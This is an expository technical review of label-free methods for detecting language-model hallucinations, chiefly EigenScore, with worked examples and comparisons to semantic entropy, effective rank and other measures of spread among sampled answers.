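# Detecting language model hallucinations without labels from the consistency of internal embeddings across sampled answers

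## What does a label-free hallucination detector try to detect?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It answers questions fluently even when its training didn't supply the relevant fact, so some of its answers are false. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that the model presents as fact. A hallucination detector flags these statements, ideally before anyone acts on them. One can check each answer against a reference source, or train a classifier on thousands of answers that people have marked true or false. Both methods are expensive, and neither helps with questions that nobody can answer yet. A label-free detector needs no marked answers. It uses the model's output and internal numbers, for example by measuring how much the answers differ when the model is asked the same question ten times.

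Researchers have never agreed on what counts as a hallucination. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited the papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% define hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Most experiments on label-free detection count any wrong answer to a test question as a hallucination.

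### How a model produces an answer

A model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one, often three or four characters long. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

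Temperature is the number the program divides the scores by before the softmax. Suppose three candidate tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5, they are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the program picks the highest-scoring token more often. As the temperature approaches zero, it picks that token every time, which researchers call greedy decoding. A detector that compares samples needs the samples to vary, but there is no standard temperature. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) drew ten answers per question at temperature 0.5, while *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) drew ten at temperature 1.

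A language model cannot take back a token it has generated. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Pluto is the smallest". Each word is likely given the words before it, but few true endings remain, and GPT-4 finished the sentence by wrongly calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet. A model can therefore produce a false sentence even if its internal state contains some sign that the sentence is false, and several of the detectors look for that sign.

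The model computes these internal numbers in layers, and each layer produces a vector for every token, called the hidden state. Azaria and Mitchell used OPT-6.7b and LLaMA2-7b, which both have 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. They expected the layers near the input to handle low-level features of the text and the last layer to focus on the next token, so they tried several layers from the middle upward.

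Comparing whole answers requires one vector per answer, called the answer embedding. A common choice is the hidden state of the answer's last token. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (Yao, Feng and Xia, 2026) explains that in these models a token's hidden state can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the last token's state can reflect the entire answer. Chen and colleagues take that state from the middle layer, layer 16 of 32. The usual alternative is to average the hidden states of all the tokens.

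### Scattered guesses and repeated errors

Detectors that sample assume that a model gives the same answer each time if it knows the answer and different ones if it is guessing, which may be called the consistency hypothesis. "Knows" here means little more than that training has put most of the probability on one answer. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates the hypothesis with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", "footballer" gets a high probability and "carpenter" a very low one, because the training text probably mentioned Messi many times. After "John Smith is a", the distribution is likely to be flat. In twenty samples, the model would call Messi a footballer nearly every time but give John Smith a range of professions.

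When a question has a single answer, disagreement among samples is good evidence of error. If ten samples divide evenly among five incompatible answers, at most two can be right. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct, because a model that learned a popular misconception may repeat it in every sample.

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations, from consistent errors, where they say their method does not help. For example, when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gives the correct variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D, depending only on the random seed. Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" for nearly the opposite, an error that persists across every rephrasing and sampling setting they try. To avoid confusion, the two kinds of error are better called "scattered guesses" and "self-consistent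 errors".

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) turns the second of these into a definition. A wrong greedy answer is a self-consistent error if *k* further answers, sampled at a temperature above zero, all have the same meaning as the greedy answer. If even one differs in meaning, the error is inconsistent. Tan and colleagues used 15 samples at temperature 0.5. The label depends on those choices, since a sixteenth sample might break the agreement. It therefore describes a model under a given sampling procedure and does not explain why the error arose. Self-consistent errors are a problem for detection because, as the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) notes, samples that all agree on the same false statement earn a high consistency score.

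Detectors also make the opposite mistake. Farquhar and colleagues asked one model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". These answers do not conflict, but the detector treated them as different and flagged a possible hallucination. These methods measure instability directly and infer falsehood from it.

### Scores built from probabilities and texts

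The cheapest baseline needs a single answer. Perplexity, in the form that Chen and colleagues use, is the average surprise per token:

perplexity = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*ₜ

Here *n* is the number of tokens and *p*ₜ is the probability the model gave token *t* when generating it. Textbooks usually take the exponential of this quantity, which leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. The program computes these probabilities anyway, so the score takes almost no extra computation. But it gives a filler word as much weight as the name or date that determines whether the answer is correct.

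Length-normalized entropy averages the same quantity over *K* sampled answers:

*H* = −(1/*K*) Σₖ (1/*n*ₖ) Σₜ log *p*ₖₜ

Malinin and Gales (2020) devised it in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* for groups of models doing translation and speech recognition. It divides by length because longer answers tend to be less probable, even when the model is just as sure of each token. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35, and twenty have 0.12. Farquhar and colleagues also use this correction, though they admit that it has little theoretical justification.

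Lexical similarity ignores the probabilities and compares the texts. It is the average, over all pairs of sampled answers, of a word-overlap measure called ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order:

*S* = (1/*C*) Σ sim(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ), with *C* = *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs

Ten sampled answers make 45 pairs, and low consistency across those pairs suggests a hallucination. Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) used a forerunner of this idea in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* to judge translations without any training beyond that of the translation system itself.

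SelfCheckGPT, the method of Manakul and colleagues, checks a response sentence by sentence, which suits longer passages. It compares each sentence with further responses sampled from the same prompt (20 in their experiments). The check has five variants. One uses a natural language inference model, a smaller model trained to decide whether one text implies or contradicts another, and scores a sentence by the average probability that the samples contradict it. Another prompts a language model to judge whether each sample supports the sentence, counts "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1, and takes the mean. The method needs only the text of the responses, so it also works on models available only through a company's interface.

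Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced, deals with the trouble that one answer can take many forms. It puts two sampled answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, adds up the probabilities within each group *c*, and computes the entropy over groups:

*SE* = −Σ *p*(*c*) log *p*(*c*)

Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94. If the second answer were "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over wordings would still be 0.94, but the entropy over meanings would fall to 0.33, because two of the answers would mean the same thing and have a combined probability of 0.9. When token probabilities are unavailable, Farquhar and colleagues replace *p*(*c*) with the share of samples that fall into each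 group.

### Why researchers turned to internal vectors

Semantic entropy compares the meanings of answers by using a second model to judge whether their texts imply each other. Chen and colleagues argue that this is indirect, because the generating model already had a dense representation of the whole answer and lost information when it converted that representation to words. Comparing answer embeddings avoids both the conversion and the second model. Distances between embeddings can also capture degrees of similarity, whereas an implication test must either group "1998" and "1 October 1998" together or separate them. By this reasoning, paraphrases of one answer should have embeddings that are close together, and incompatible answers should have embeddings that are farther apart. Chen and colleagues summarize this spread in a score they call EigenScore.

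This is a reason to try the vectors, but it doesn't show that they work better. A hidden state also reflects wording and position, so the distance between two embeddings may not reflect a difference in meaning. Such a detector can also be used only by someone who can run the model and read its hidden states, which excludes most customers of a commercial model.

### Three kinds of detector

The most useful way to sort the detectors is by the data they learn from. Some, including semantic entropy and EigenScore, need no training data. They sample several answers to the same question and measure how much the answers differ in their words, meanings or embedding vectors. This takes more computation for every question, since the model must generate *K* answers instead of one.

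Other detectors train a classifier on an unlabeled pool, a stock of the model's past answers that nobody has checked. Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, describe the pool as a mixture of true and hallucinated answers:

*P*(pool) = (1 − π) *P*(true) + π *P*(hallucinated)

The share π is unknown, and so is whether any given answer is hallucinated. A rule therefore uses the hidden states to assign each answer a guessed label, called a pseudo-label, and the classifier is trained on these. Once trained, the classifier needs only one answer per question. Its accuracy depends on the rule, because a classifier trained on wrong pseudo-labels learns to reproduce their errors.

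Supervised probes learn from answers or statements already labeled true or false. Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, fed each to a language model, and trained a small neural network to tell true from false using the model's hidden states. They always tested the network on a topic left out of its training, to check that it had not just learned patterns specific to the training topics. Although probes need labels, they are the standard of comparison here because they show how much a detector can learn from the same hidden states when it has them.

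*MultiHaluDet* (2026) instead divides detectors into those that prompt the model about its own answer, those that use token probabilities, those that check consistency, and classifiers. This puts classifiers trained on pseudo-labels in the same group as classifiers trained on verified statements, so it hides which ones need the costly labels that label-free detection is meant to avoid.

### How researchers grade a detector

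Researchers usually score a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one.

Suppose a detector scores six answers. The three wrong ones get 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and the three right ones get 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one makes nine pairs. The wrong answers at 0.9 and 0.6 outrank all three right ones, giving six correctly ordered pairs. The wrong answer at 0.2, perhaps a self-consistent error, outranks only the right one at 0.1. Seven of the nine pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.78. A perfect ranking would score 1, and random scores would average 0.5. An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tends to score right answers higher than wrong ones.

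AUROC needs no threshold, so it is convenient for comparing detectors whose scores are on different scales, but it does not help a user choose a threshold. It also does not depend on how common errors are, so a detector with a good AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms on a model that is seldom wrong.

Evaluating a detector requires correctness labels, even if the detector itself uses none. These labels usually come from a question-answering dataset with reference answers and a rule for deciding whether the model's answer matches. Chen and colleagues accepted an answer if its ROUGE-L overlap with the reference exceeded 0.5. Du and colleagues used BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity, with the same cutoff. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge whether a sentence-length answer meant the same as the reference, and checked its judgments against human ones. They graded a separate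 answer, drawn at temperature 0.1 as the model's best attempt, rather than one of the ten used to compute the score. Manakul and colleagues had no reference answers for their machine-written biographies, so human annotators marked each of the 1,908 sentences as accurate, slightly inaccurate or badly inaccurate.

Studies differ on whether refusals count as hallucinations. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of several of these detectors, uses a judge model to sort answers into correct, incorrect and refused, and counts the refusals as hallucinations. Kim and colleagues say that "I don't know" is not a hallucination, because it warns the reader. A detector that flags refusals therefore scores better under the first definition than under the second.

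## How does EigenScore turn sampled answers into a hallucination score?

EigenScore summarizes how spread out a question's answer embeddings are in a single number. It is the main part of INSIDE, Chen and colleagues' detection method. Later studies of label-free detection often use EigenScore as a baseline. INSIDE also includes feature clipping, which trims extreme values from the hidden states during generation so that the model is less likely to repeat the same wrong answer.

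### From ten answers to one score

The method first samples ten answers at temperature 0.5, drawing each token from the five most probable. It then takes the middle-layer state of each answer's last token. With LLaMA-7B, this gives ten vectors of 4,096 numbers each.

The program then compares the vectors by taking inner products. It multiplies the matching coordinates of two vectors and adds up the results. The inner product is zero if the vectors are perpendicular, and for vectors of a given length it is largest if they point the same way. Ten vectors fill a 10-by-10 table, the Gram matrix, in which row *i* and column *j* hold the inner product of answers *i* and *j*. The diagonal holds the squared length of each vector. In symbols,

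*G* = *Z*ᵀ*JZ*

where *Z* has the ten embeddings as its columns and *J* is a centering matrix, which subtracts from each embedding the average of its own coordinates. Chen and colleagues call *G* a covariance matrix, though it is not quite one.

In the last step, the program adds a small number, α = 0.001, to each diagonal entry, finds the ten eigenvalues λ of the result and averages their logarithms:

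EigenScore = (1/*K*) log det(*G* + α*I*) = (1/*K*) Σ log λᵢ

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The determinant, det, equals the product of the eigenvalues, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. A higher score means the embeddings are more spread out, so the answer is more suspect.

### What the eigenvalues measure

Each eigenvalue of the Gram matrix is the part of the vectors' total squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The first direction captures as much of this total as any single direction can, and each later one captures as much as possible of what remains. If all ten answers have the same embedding, the first direction captures everything and the other nine eigenvalues are zero.

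For example, suppose two sampled answers have embeddings of length 1, and the cosine of the angle between the embeddings is *c*. Their Gram matrix has 1 in both diagonal entries and *c* in the other two, so its eigenvalues are 1 + *c* and 1 − *c*.

| Angle between the two embeddings | Eigenvalues | Average log₁₀ after adding 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| None (*c* = 1) | 2 and 0 | −1.35 |
| Small (*c* = 0.9) | 1.9 and 0.1 | −0.36 |
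| Right angle (*c* = 0) | 1 and 1 | 0.00 |

The eigenvalues add up to 2 in every row, so the score depends on how evenly that total is divided among the directions. Lowering the cosine from 1 (identical vectors) to 0.9 raises the score by 0.99, while lowering it from 0.9 to 0 (a right angle) adds only 0.36. The score is most sensitive to the first departure from exact agreement because the logarithm falls steeply near zero.

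The first row also shows why the formula includes α. Without it, the second eigenvalue would be zero and its logarithm would be minus infinity, so every question with at least two identical answers would get the same score.

### Worked examples from LLaMA-7B

Chen and colleagues print the samples and eigenvalues for 16 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. One asks who has won the most Stanley Cups. LLaMA-7B answered "the detroit red wings" all ten times, but the right answer is the Montreal Canadiens. The matrix has one eigenvalue of 5.235 and nine of 0.001. The base-10 logarithm of 5.235 is 0.719, and that of 0.001 is −3, so

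(0.719 + 9 × (−3)) / 10 = −2.63

The printed score is also −2.63. The formula does not specify the base of the logarithm, and natural logarithms would give −6.05. Base 10 reproduces all 16 printed scores to within 0.01.

Another question is where the body best absorbs iron. The samples include "in the liver", "small intestine", "in the intestines", "fat" and "fatty tissues". This time seven eigenvalues exceed 0.001: 3.716, 0.434, 0.378, 0.175, 0.099, 0.042 and 0.025. Their logarithms add up to −4.95, and the three remaining eigenvalues contribute −9, so the score is −13.95 / 10, or −1.40.

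For these examples, Chen and colleagues flag an answer if its score is above −1.74, the threshold that maximizes √(TPR × (1 − FPR)). TPR is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags, and FPR is the share of correct answers that it flags by mistake. Calculating either share requires labeled answers, so a user who wants a yes-or-no verdict needs some labels, even though the score itself needs none. The iron answer is above the threshold, and the appendix counts it as a hallucination that EigenScore caught. However, the graded answer was "in the small intestine" and the reference answer was "in the duodenum", the first part of the small intestine, so the model's answer was imprecise rather than false.

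A third question asks what the German princes who chose the Holy Roman Emperor were called. LLaMA-7B correctly answered "electors" all ten times. One eigenvalue is 4.877 and the other nine are 0.001, which gives a score of −2.63, the same as for the Red Wings. Before rounding, the two scores differ by 0.003, only because the vectors differ in length. No threshold on EigenScore can usefully separate a right answer from a wrong one if the model repeats each one word for word.

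The lowest score of the 16, −2.67, is for a question about who the player is in the video game *Assassin's Creed 4*. The model answered "Edward Kenway" ten times. The appendix lists this as a hallucination that EigenScore missed, because the reference answer is "third-person perspective". But Edward Kenway is the game's main character, so the reference answer is wrong and the low score was appropriate.

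### The score largely counts distinct wordings

In all 16 cases, the number of eigenvalues above 0.001 equals the number of different strings among the ten samples. The scores follow that count closely:

| Different strings among ten samples | Questions | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −2.67 to −2.63 |
| 2 | 2 | −2.42 and −2.40 |
| 3 | 1 | −2.23 |
| 5 | 2 | −1.85 and −1.69 |
| 6 | 4 | −1.62 to −1.41 |
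| 7 | 2 | −1.60 and −1.40 |
| 9 | 1 | −1.05 |

The correlation between the count and the score is 0.99. Chen and colleagues picked these questions as illustrations, so the figure may not hold for the whole dataset, but the formula explains why the link is strong. Identical strings after the same question produce identical embeddings, so ten samples with *m* different strings can span at most *m* directions. Each of the other 10 − *m* eigenvalues stays at 0.001, which has a logarithm of −3 and lowers the average by 0.3. The presence of a direction affects the score more than how far the answers spread along it. A new direction with an eigenvalue of 0.1 replaces one of those −3s with −1, which raises the score by 0.2, and making that eigenvalue ten times as large would add only another 0.1.

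As a result, trivial differences in wording can affect the score nearly as much as differences in meaning. Asked for the top wine-producing states, LLaMA-7B answered "California" eight times and "california" twice. The lower-case letter created a second eigenvalue of 0.113 and a score of −2.42. Asked who sang on a Pink Floyd track, this time with feature clipping on, the model named Freddie Mercury nine times and Claire Torry once. The second eigenvalue was 0.315 and the score was −2.38, only 0.04 higher than in the California example.

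The embeddings themselves distinguished the two cases much better. Suppose *n* of the *K* samples share one embedding, the others share a second one, both have length *s*, and the cosine between them is *c*. The product of the two nonzero eigenvalues is then

λ₁λ₂ = *n*(*K* − *n*) *s*⁴ (1 − *c*²)

The printed eigenvalues imply a cosine of about 0.93 between "California" and "california", and about 0.55 between the two singers. In the middle layer, changing the capital letter therefore made much less difference than changing the singer. Taking the logarithm and dividing it by ten removes most of that contrast from the score.

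By the same equation, the score depends little on how often the model gives each answer. Changing the split from nine against one to five against five raises *n*(*K* − *n*) from 9 to 25, which adds 0.04 to the score, while the first sample that differs from the rest can add about 0.25. Entropy over the two answers would rise from 0.33 to 0.69, so a detector based on semantic entropy would rate the even split as far more uncertain.

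This makes the threshold of −1.74 hard to reach with only a few different answers. The squared lengths of the embeddings in these cases average at most about 0.54 per question. At that value, two perpendicular embeddings in a five-five split score −2.31, so a model that answered "yes" five times and "no" five times would pass as consistent. Even four perpendicular embeddings, spread as evenly as possible across the ten samples, score −1.75, so the detector can flag an answer only if the samples contain at least five different strings. Fitting the threshold to yes-or-no questions would lower it, but one fitted to mixed questions would tend to miss errors on questions with few possible answers.

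Two questions, each with five different answer strings, show the opposite mistake. Asked which body part takes up most of the primary motor cortex, the model mentioned the hand in eight of ten samples, and the score was −1.69. Asked who said "have you no sense of decency", it named Joseph Welch, the right answer, in only five samples. The others named Joseph McCarthy or Stalin, yet the score was lower, at −1.85. The answers to the second question disagree more in meaning, but several differ only slightly in form, such as "joseph mccarthy" and "joe mccarthy", and slight variants add small eigenvalues. EigenScore happened to be right about both answers, since the reference answer to the motor cortex question is "face".

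The value of α also affects the ranking. A question about the second book in the *Alchemyst* series produced six different strings, one fewer than the iron question, but the spread along its extra directions was greater. With α at 0.001, the iron question scores slightly higher, −1.40 against −1.41. With α at 0.1, the book question would score higher, −0.55 against −0.60. With α at 0.000001, the iron question would lead by 0.31. A small α makes the score behave like a count of directions, while a larger one gives more weight to their sizes. Chen and colleagues varied the number of samples, the layer, the temperature and the number of candidate tokens, but kept α at 0.001. They also did not compare EigenScore with a plain count of different strings, which would have shown how much the embeddings add to that count.

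### Is EigenScore an entropy?

Chen and colleagues justify the formula by saying that it represents the differential entropy of the answers in the embedding space. Differential entropy extends ordinary entropy from a list of separate outcomes to a continuous quantity. For a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in *d* dimensions, it is

*H* = ½ log det *C* + (*d*/2)(log 2π + 1)

where *C* is the *d*-by-*d* covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together from one answer to the next. The second term is constant, so the entropy depends only on log det *C*. EigenScore is also a log determinant, and the argument rests on that resemblance.

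The Gaussian entropy formula is hard to apply here because there are far fewer answers than coordinates. Ten vectors can vary around their mean in at most nine directions, so a covariance matrix estimated from them has at least 4,087 zero eigenvalues out of 4,096, and its determinant is zero. *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* (2025) notes that a Gaussian with such a matrix has a differential entropy of minus infinity. *Understanding Neural Networks with Logarithm Determinant Entropy Estimator* (2021), which Chen and colleagues cite for the formula, also lists zero determinants as one difficulty with using it.

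Cai, Liang and Zhou (2013) proved in *Law of Log Determinant of Sample Covariance Matrix and Optimal Estimation* that when there are more dimensions than samples, no method can estimate the log determinant with an error that shrinks to zero as the data grow. This holds even if the coordinates are known to be independent and to have the same variance. Chen and colleagues also cite this paper, as support for using the determinant to measure spread.

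The difference in size between EigenScore's 10-by-10 matrix and a 4,096-by-4,096 covariance matrix matters less than it may seem. For any table *Z* of embeddings, *Z*ᵀ*Z* and *ZZ*ᵀ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so

log det(*Z*ᵀ*Z* + α*I*ₖ) = log det(*ZZ*ᵀ + α*I*_d) − (*d* − *K*) log α

where *I*ₖ and *I*_d are identity matrices of size *K* and *d*. The last term is the same for every question, so the small matrix ranks questions exactly as the large one would, at a fraction of the computation. The α on the right amounts to blurring every embedding by a little random noise in all 4,096 directions. With properly centered vectors, EigenScore would be a scaled and shifted version of the entropy of a Gaussian fitted to the blurred embeddings.

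But the matrix *J* does not center the vectors properly. A covariance matrix measures variation around the average answer, so its calculation should subtract the mean embedding of the ten samples from each one. *J* instead subtracts from each embedding the average of its own coordinates. If two identical answers have the embedding (3, 5, 10), whose coordinates average 6, *J* turns both vectors into (−3, −1, 4). Their inner product is 26, so the Gram matrix has 26 in every entry and eigenvalues of 52 and 0. Subtracting the mean of the two samples would turn both vectors into (0, 0, 0) and make both eigenvalues 0, as expected for answers that do not vary.

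The Red Wings example confirms that the published scores use the first kind of centering. Ten identical answers have no variance, so a true covariance matrix would have ten eigenvalues of 0.001 after adding α, and the score would be exactly −3. The printed eigenvalue of 5.235 is the squared length the ten vectors share. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.eigenscore*, part of an open-source library of uncertainty measures, follows the same formula. Its centering matrix is as large as the embedding's dimension, so it removes each vector's own coordinate average. It also uses natural logarithms, which multiplies every score by 2.303. This changes the threshold from −1.74 to −4.01 but leaves the rankings and the AUROC unchanged.

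*Generation Space Size* (Yu, Jabbar and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant that does subtract the mean over samples. Its centering matrix is *I*ₖ − **11**ᵀ/*K*, where **1** is a column of *K* ones.

The error in centering undermines the entropy claim more than it harms the detector. Moving a distribution leaves its entropy unchanged but can change EigenScore, because the first eigenvalue includes the length of the average embedding. In practice that eigenvalue has little effect on the score. It is 2.110 in the Kenway case and 5.235 in the Red Wings case, but the scores differ by only 0.04. *Semantic Volume* (2025) makes a similar argument about a related score: with many dimensions, the uncentered log determinant is essentially a shifted version of the covariance's log determinant.

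EigenScore can be interpreted more exactly in terms of volume, without a Gaussian assumption or a covariance matrix. The square root of det(*Z*ᵀ*Z*) is the volume of the many-dimensional box whose edges are the embeddings. The box is almost flat if the embeddings nearly coincide and large if they point in different directions. EigenScore is the logarithm of that volume, up to a constant factor, with α added to keep the box from becoming completely flat.

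Volume depends on how the answers differ from one another, not on whether they fit the question. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) tested this with questions about pictures. It kept the model's sampled answers fixed and recomputed the scores after adding noise to the picture, blacking it out or removing it. EigenScore's AUROC barely changed, but the AUROC of length-normalized entropy fell.

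### The choice of layer and token

EigenScore depends on which hidden state represents the answer. Chen and colleagues compared layers using LLaMA-7B and CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages of text. Layers near the middle gave clearly better results than the earliest layers or the last one. Chen and colleagues also report that the last token's state works better than the average over all tokens, and suggest that it retains more information about truthfulness. But their plot compares the last token at layer 17 with the token average at the final layer, which did poorly in their layer comparison, so the difference may come from the layer.

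Other studies found the layer less important. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) used effective rank, which measures spread as a count of distinct directions, on ten samples per question from Llama-2-7b-chat. Averaged over four question sets, effective rank had an AUROC of 0.764 with the middle layer and 0.763 with the last layer. EigenScore scored 0.762 in the same comparison.

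Yu and colleagues also found little difference between layers, but averaging over tokens consistently did better than using the last token, the reverse of the original result. They wrote 9,300 pairs of prompts in which one prompt allows more good answers than the other, such as "Write an email" and "Write an email to Dan", and tested whether each measure gave the broader prompt the higher score, rather than whether it detected hallucinations. The last-token version, taken from the last layer, was right for 52% of pairs on average over five models, where guessing would be right for 50%. A version that averaged over tokens and over a range of later layers was right for 64%.

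The same experiment raises doubt about whether internal states hold information that the text has lost. Yu and colleagues also applied the EigenScore formula to embeddings from a separate sentence-embedding model, which saw only the finished text. That version was right for 65% of pairs, as good as the best version with internal states. On this task, the gain seems to come more from how the formula summarizes a set of vectors than from the source of the vectors. The same may not hold for wrong answers to factual questions, since a prompt can be broad without the model being wrong.

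Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, trained a small classifier on the last token's state at every layer of several models. The best layer was always an intermediate one, but its position varied with the model and the dataset, so a fixed rule such as "use layer 16 of 32" can miss it. The layer where a trained classifier works best may not be the one where the spread of embeddings is most informative. But Wang and colleagues also tested EigenScore directly, and found a relatively large gap between its AUROC at the middle layer and at its best layer.

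They also found that using the last token causes a problem with some models, which keep writing after they have answered. Asked in which corner of Missouri a radio station is located, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named the Ozark Mountains and then repeated the claim until it reached the 30-token limit in the middle of a sentence. The last token's state then reflects where the text was cut off. Two samples that give the same answer can end at different words and have quite different embeddings, which would raise EigenScore even though the answers agree. Mistral-7B-Instruct usually stops after one sentence. With the middle layer and the last token, EigenScore's mean AUROC over five question sets was 0.55 for the Llama model, close to chance, and 0.71 for the Mistral model.

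Wang and colleagues address this by cutting each answer at the end of its first sentence and using the last remaining token. This method needs no labels and improved every detector they tried, including EigenScore. The gains were much larger for Llama than for Mistral, as expected if the extra text was causing the problem. The method relies on the answer being in the first sentence, so it suits short factual questions better than long explanations.

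### The original results

Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore on four question sets. CoQA and SQuAD include a passage that contains the answer, while Natural Questions and TriviaQA require the model to rely on what it learned in training. The table gives the AUROC for LLaMA-7B. An answer counted as correct if a separate model rated its similarity to the reference answer above 0.9.

| Detector | CoQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
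|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.641 | 0.575 | 0.740 | 0.836 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.728 | 0.834 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.748 | 0.749 | 0.738 | 0.826 |
| EigenScore | 0.804 | 0.815 | 0.765 | 0.827 |

EigenScore led by a clear margin on the two datasets with passages and by a smaller one on Natural Questions. On TriviaQA it finished behind perplexity, which needs only one answer. Chen and colleagues explain that TriviaQA answers are mostly one or two words long, so averaging the surprise over tokens loses little information. The pattern was similar for LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B. EigenScore scored lower in several later tests.

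Part of EigenScore's lead over lexical similarity comes from feature clipping, which is used only in the EigenScore row. Without clipping, EigenScore scored 0.793 on CoQA and 0.759 on Natural Questions. Adding clipping to lexical similarity raised its scores to 0.766 and 0.748. When both detectors use clipping, EigenScore's lead shrinks from 0.056 to 0.038 on CoQA and from 0.027 to 0.017 on Natural Questions. EigenScore is still ahead, but word overlap between the answers already provides most of the signal.

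EigenScore's lead also depends on how strictly the experiment defines a correct answer. On CoQA, it led lexical similarity by 0.764 to 0.758 when answers counted as correct at a cutoff of 0.3 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. The lead widened to 0.835 to 0.793 at a cutoff of 0.7, and to 0.830 to 0.761 when only exact matches counted. A strict rule counts more paraphrases of the right answer as errors. EigenScore rises when the wording varies, so some of its advantage under strict rules may come from detecting varied wording instead of false content. Chen and colleagues draw a more favorable conclusion, that detectors perform better under a rigorous measure of correctness.

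They also compared EigenScore with detectors that use a second model to judge meaning. On CoQA with LLaMA-7B and five samples per question, EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.712, against 0.687 for a version of SelfCheckGPT and 0.649 for semantic entropy. They ran SelfCheckGPT themselves but took the semantic entropy figures from an earlier paper whose settings they tried to match, so small differences in prompts or sampling could account for some of the gap between EigenScore and semantic entropy.

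Chen and colleagues also compared EigenScore with inference-time intervention, which trains 1,024 small classifiers on labeled answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to test truthfulness. At the best threshold, EigenScore's accuracy on TruthfulQA was 76.7% with five example questions in the prompt and 81.3% with fifty. The previously reported accuracy for inference-time intervention was 83.3%. Chen and colleagues point out that this was its best result on the validation set, and that training on TruthfulQA limits how well the classifiers work on other subjects. EigenScore was not trained on TruthfulQA, but its threshold was chosen using the labels.

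## Do other measures of spread work better than EigenScore?

EigenScore averages the log eigenvalues of the answer embeddings' Gram matrix, and the result mostly tracks how many different strings the model produced. Other measures of spread change the formula, the vectors, or both. Effective rank uses the hidden states of the model that generated the answers. Semantic Volume, the Radial Dispersion Score and Geometric Volume use a sentence encoder, a separate and usually small model trained to turn a piece of text into one vector. These three measures need only the text of the answers, so they also work on closed models such as GPT-4o mini.

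### Four formulas

Effective rank starts from the singular values σ of the table of answer embeddings, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of its uncentered Gram matrix. Dividing each singular value by the sum of them all gives shares *p* that add up to one, like probabilities. The effective rank is the exponential of their entropy:

effective rank = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ), with *p*ᵢ = σᵢ / Σ σⱼ

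Effective rank runs from 1, when all *K* embeddings point the same way, to *K*, when they are perpendicular and equally long. It needs no α, because a singular value of zero adds nothing to the entropy. It also doesn't change if every embedding doubles in length. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* interprets the result as the effective number of different meanings among the answers, which is only approximately true. For example, two embeddings with a cosine of 0.9 have an effective rank of 1.62, even if the answers are paraphrases.

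*Semantic Volume* keeps the log determinant but takes its vectors from a sentence encoder. The program scales each vector to length 1 and projects it onto a few principal directions (20 in the hallucination tests), which gives a smaller table *V*:

Semantic Volume = log det(*V*ᵀ*V* + ε*I*), with ε = 10⁻¹⁰

Each exact repeat of an answer leaves one eigenvalue at ε, whose natural logarithm is −23, so the score depends even more heavily than EigenScore on the number of different strings. The paper nevertheless treats ε as harmless because it is much smaller than the largest eigenvalue.

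Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *Distance Is All You Need*, do without eigenvalues. Their Radial Dispersion Score scales each embedding *u* to length 1, averages the embeddings to find their centroid *ū*, and adds up the distances from it:

RDS = Σ ‖*u*ᵢ − *ū*‖₁

The subscript 1 means that each distance is the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates, rather than the straight-line distance. A weighted version gives more probable answers more influence on both the centroid and the sum. It needs token probabilities, which some closed models do not provide.

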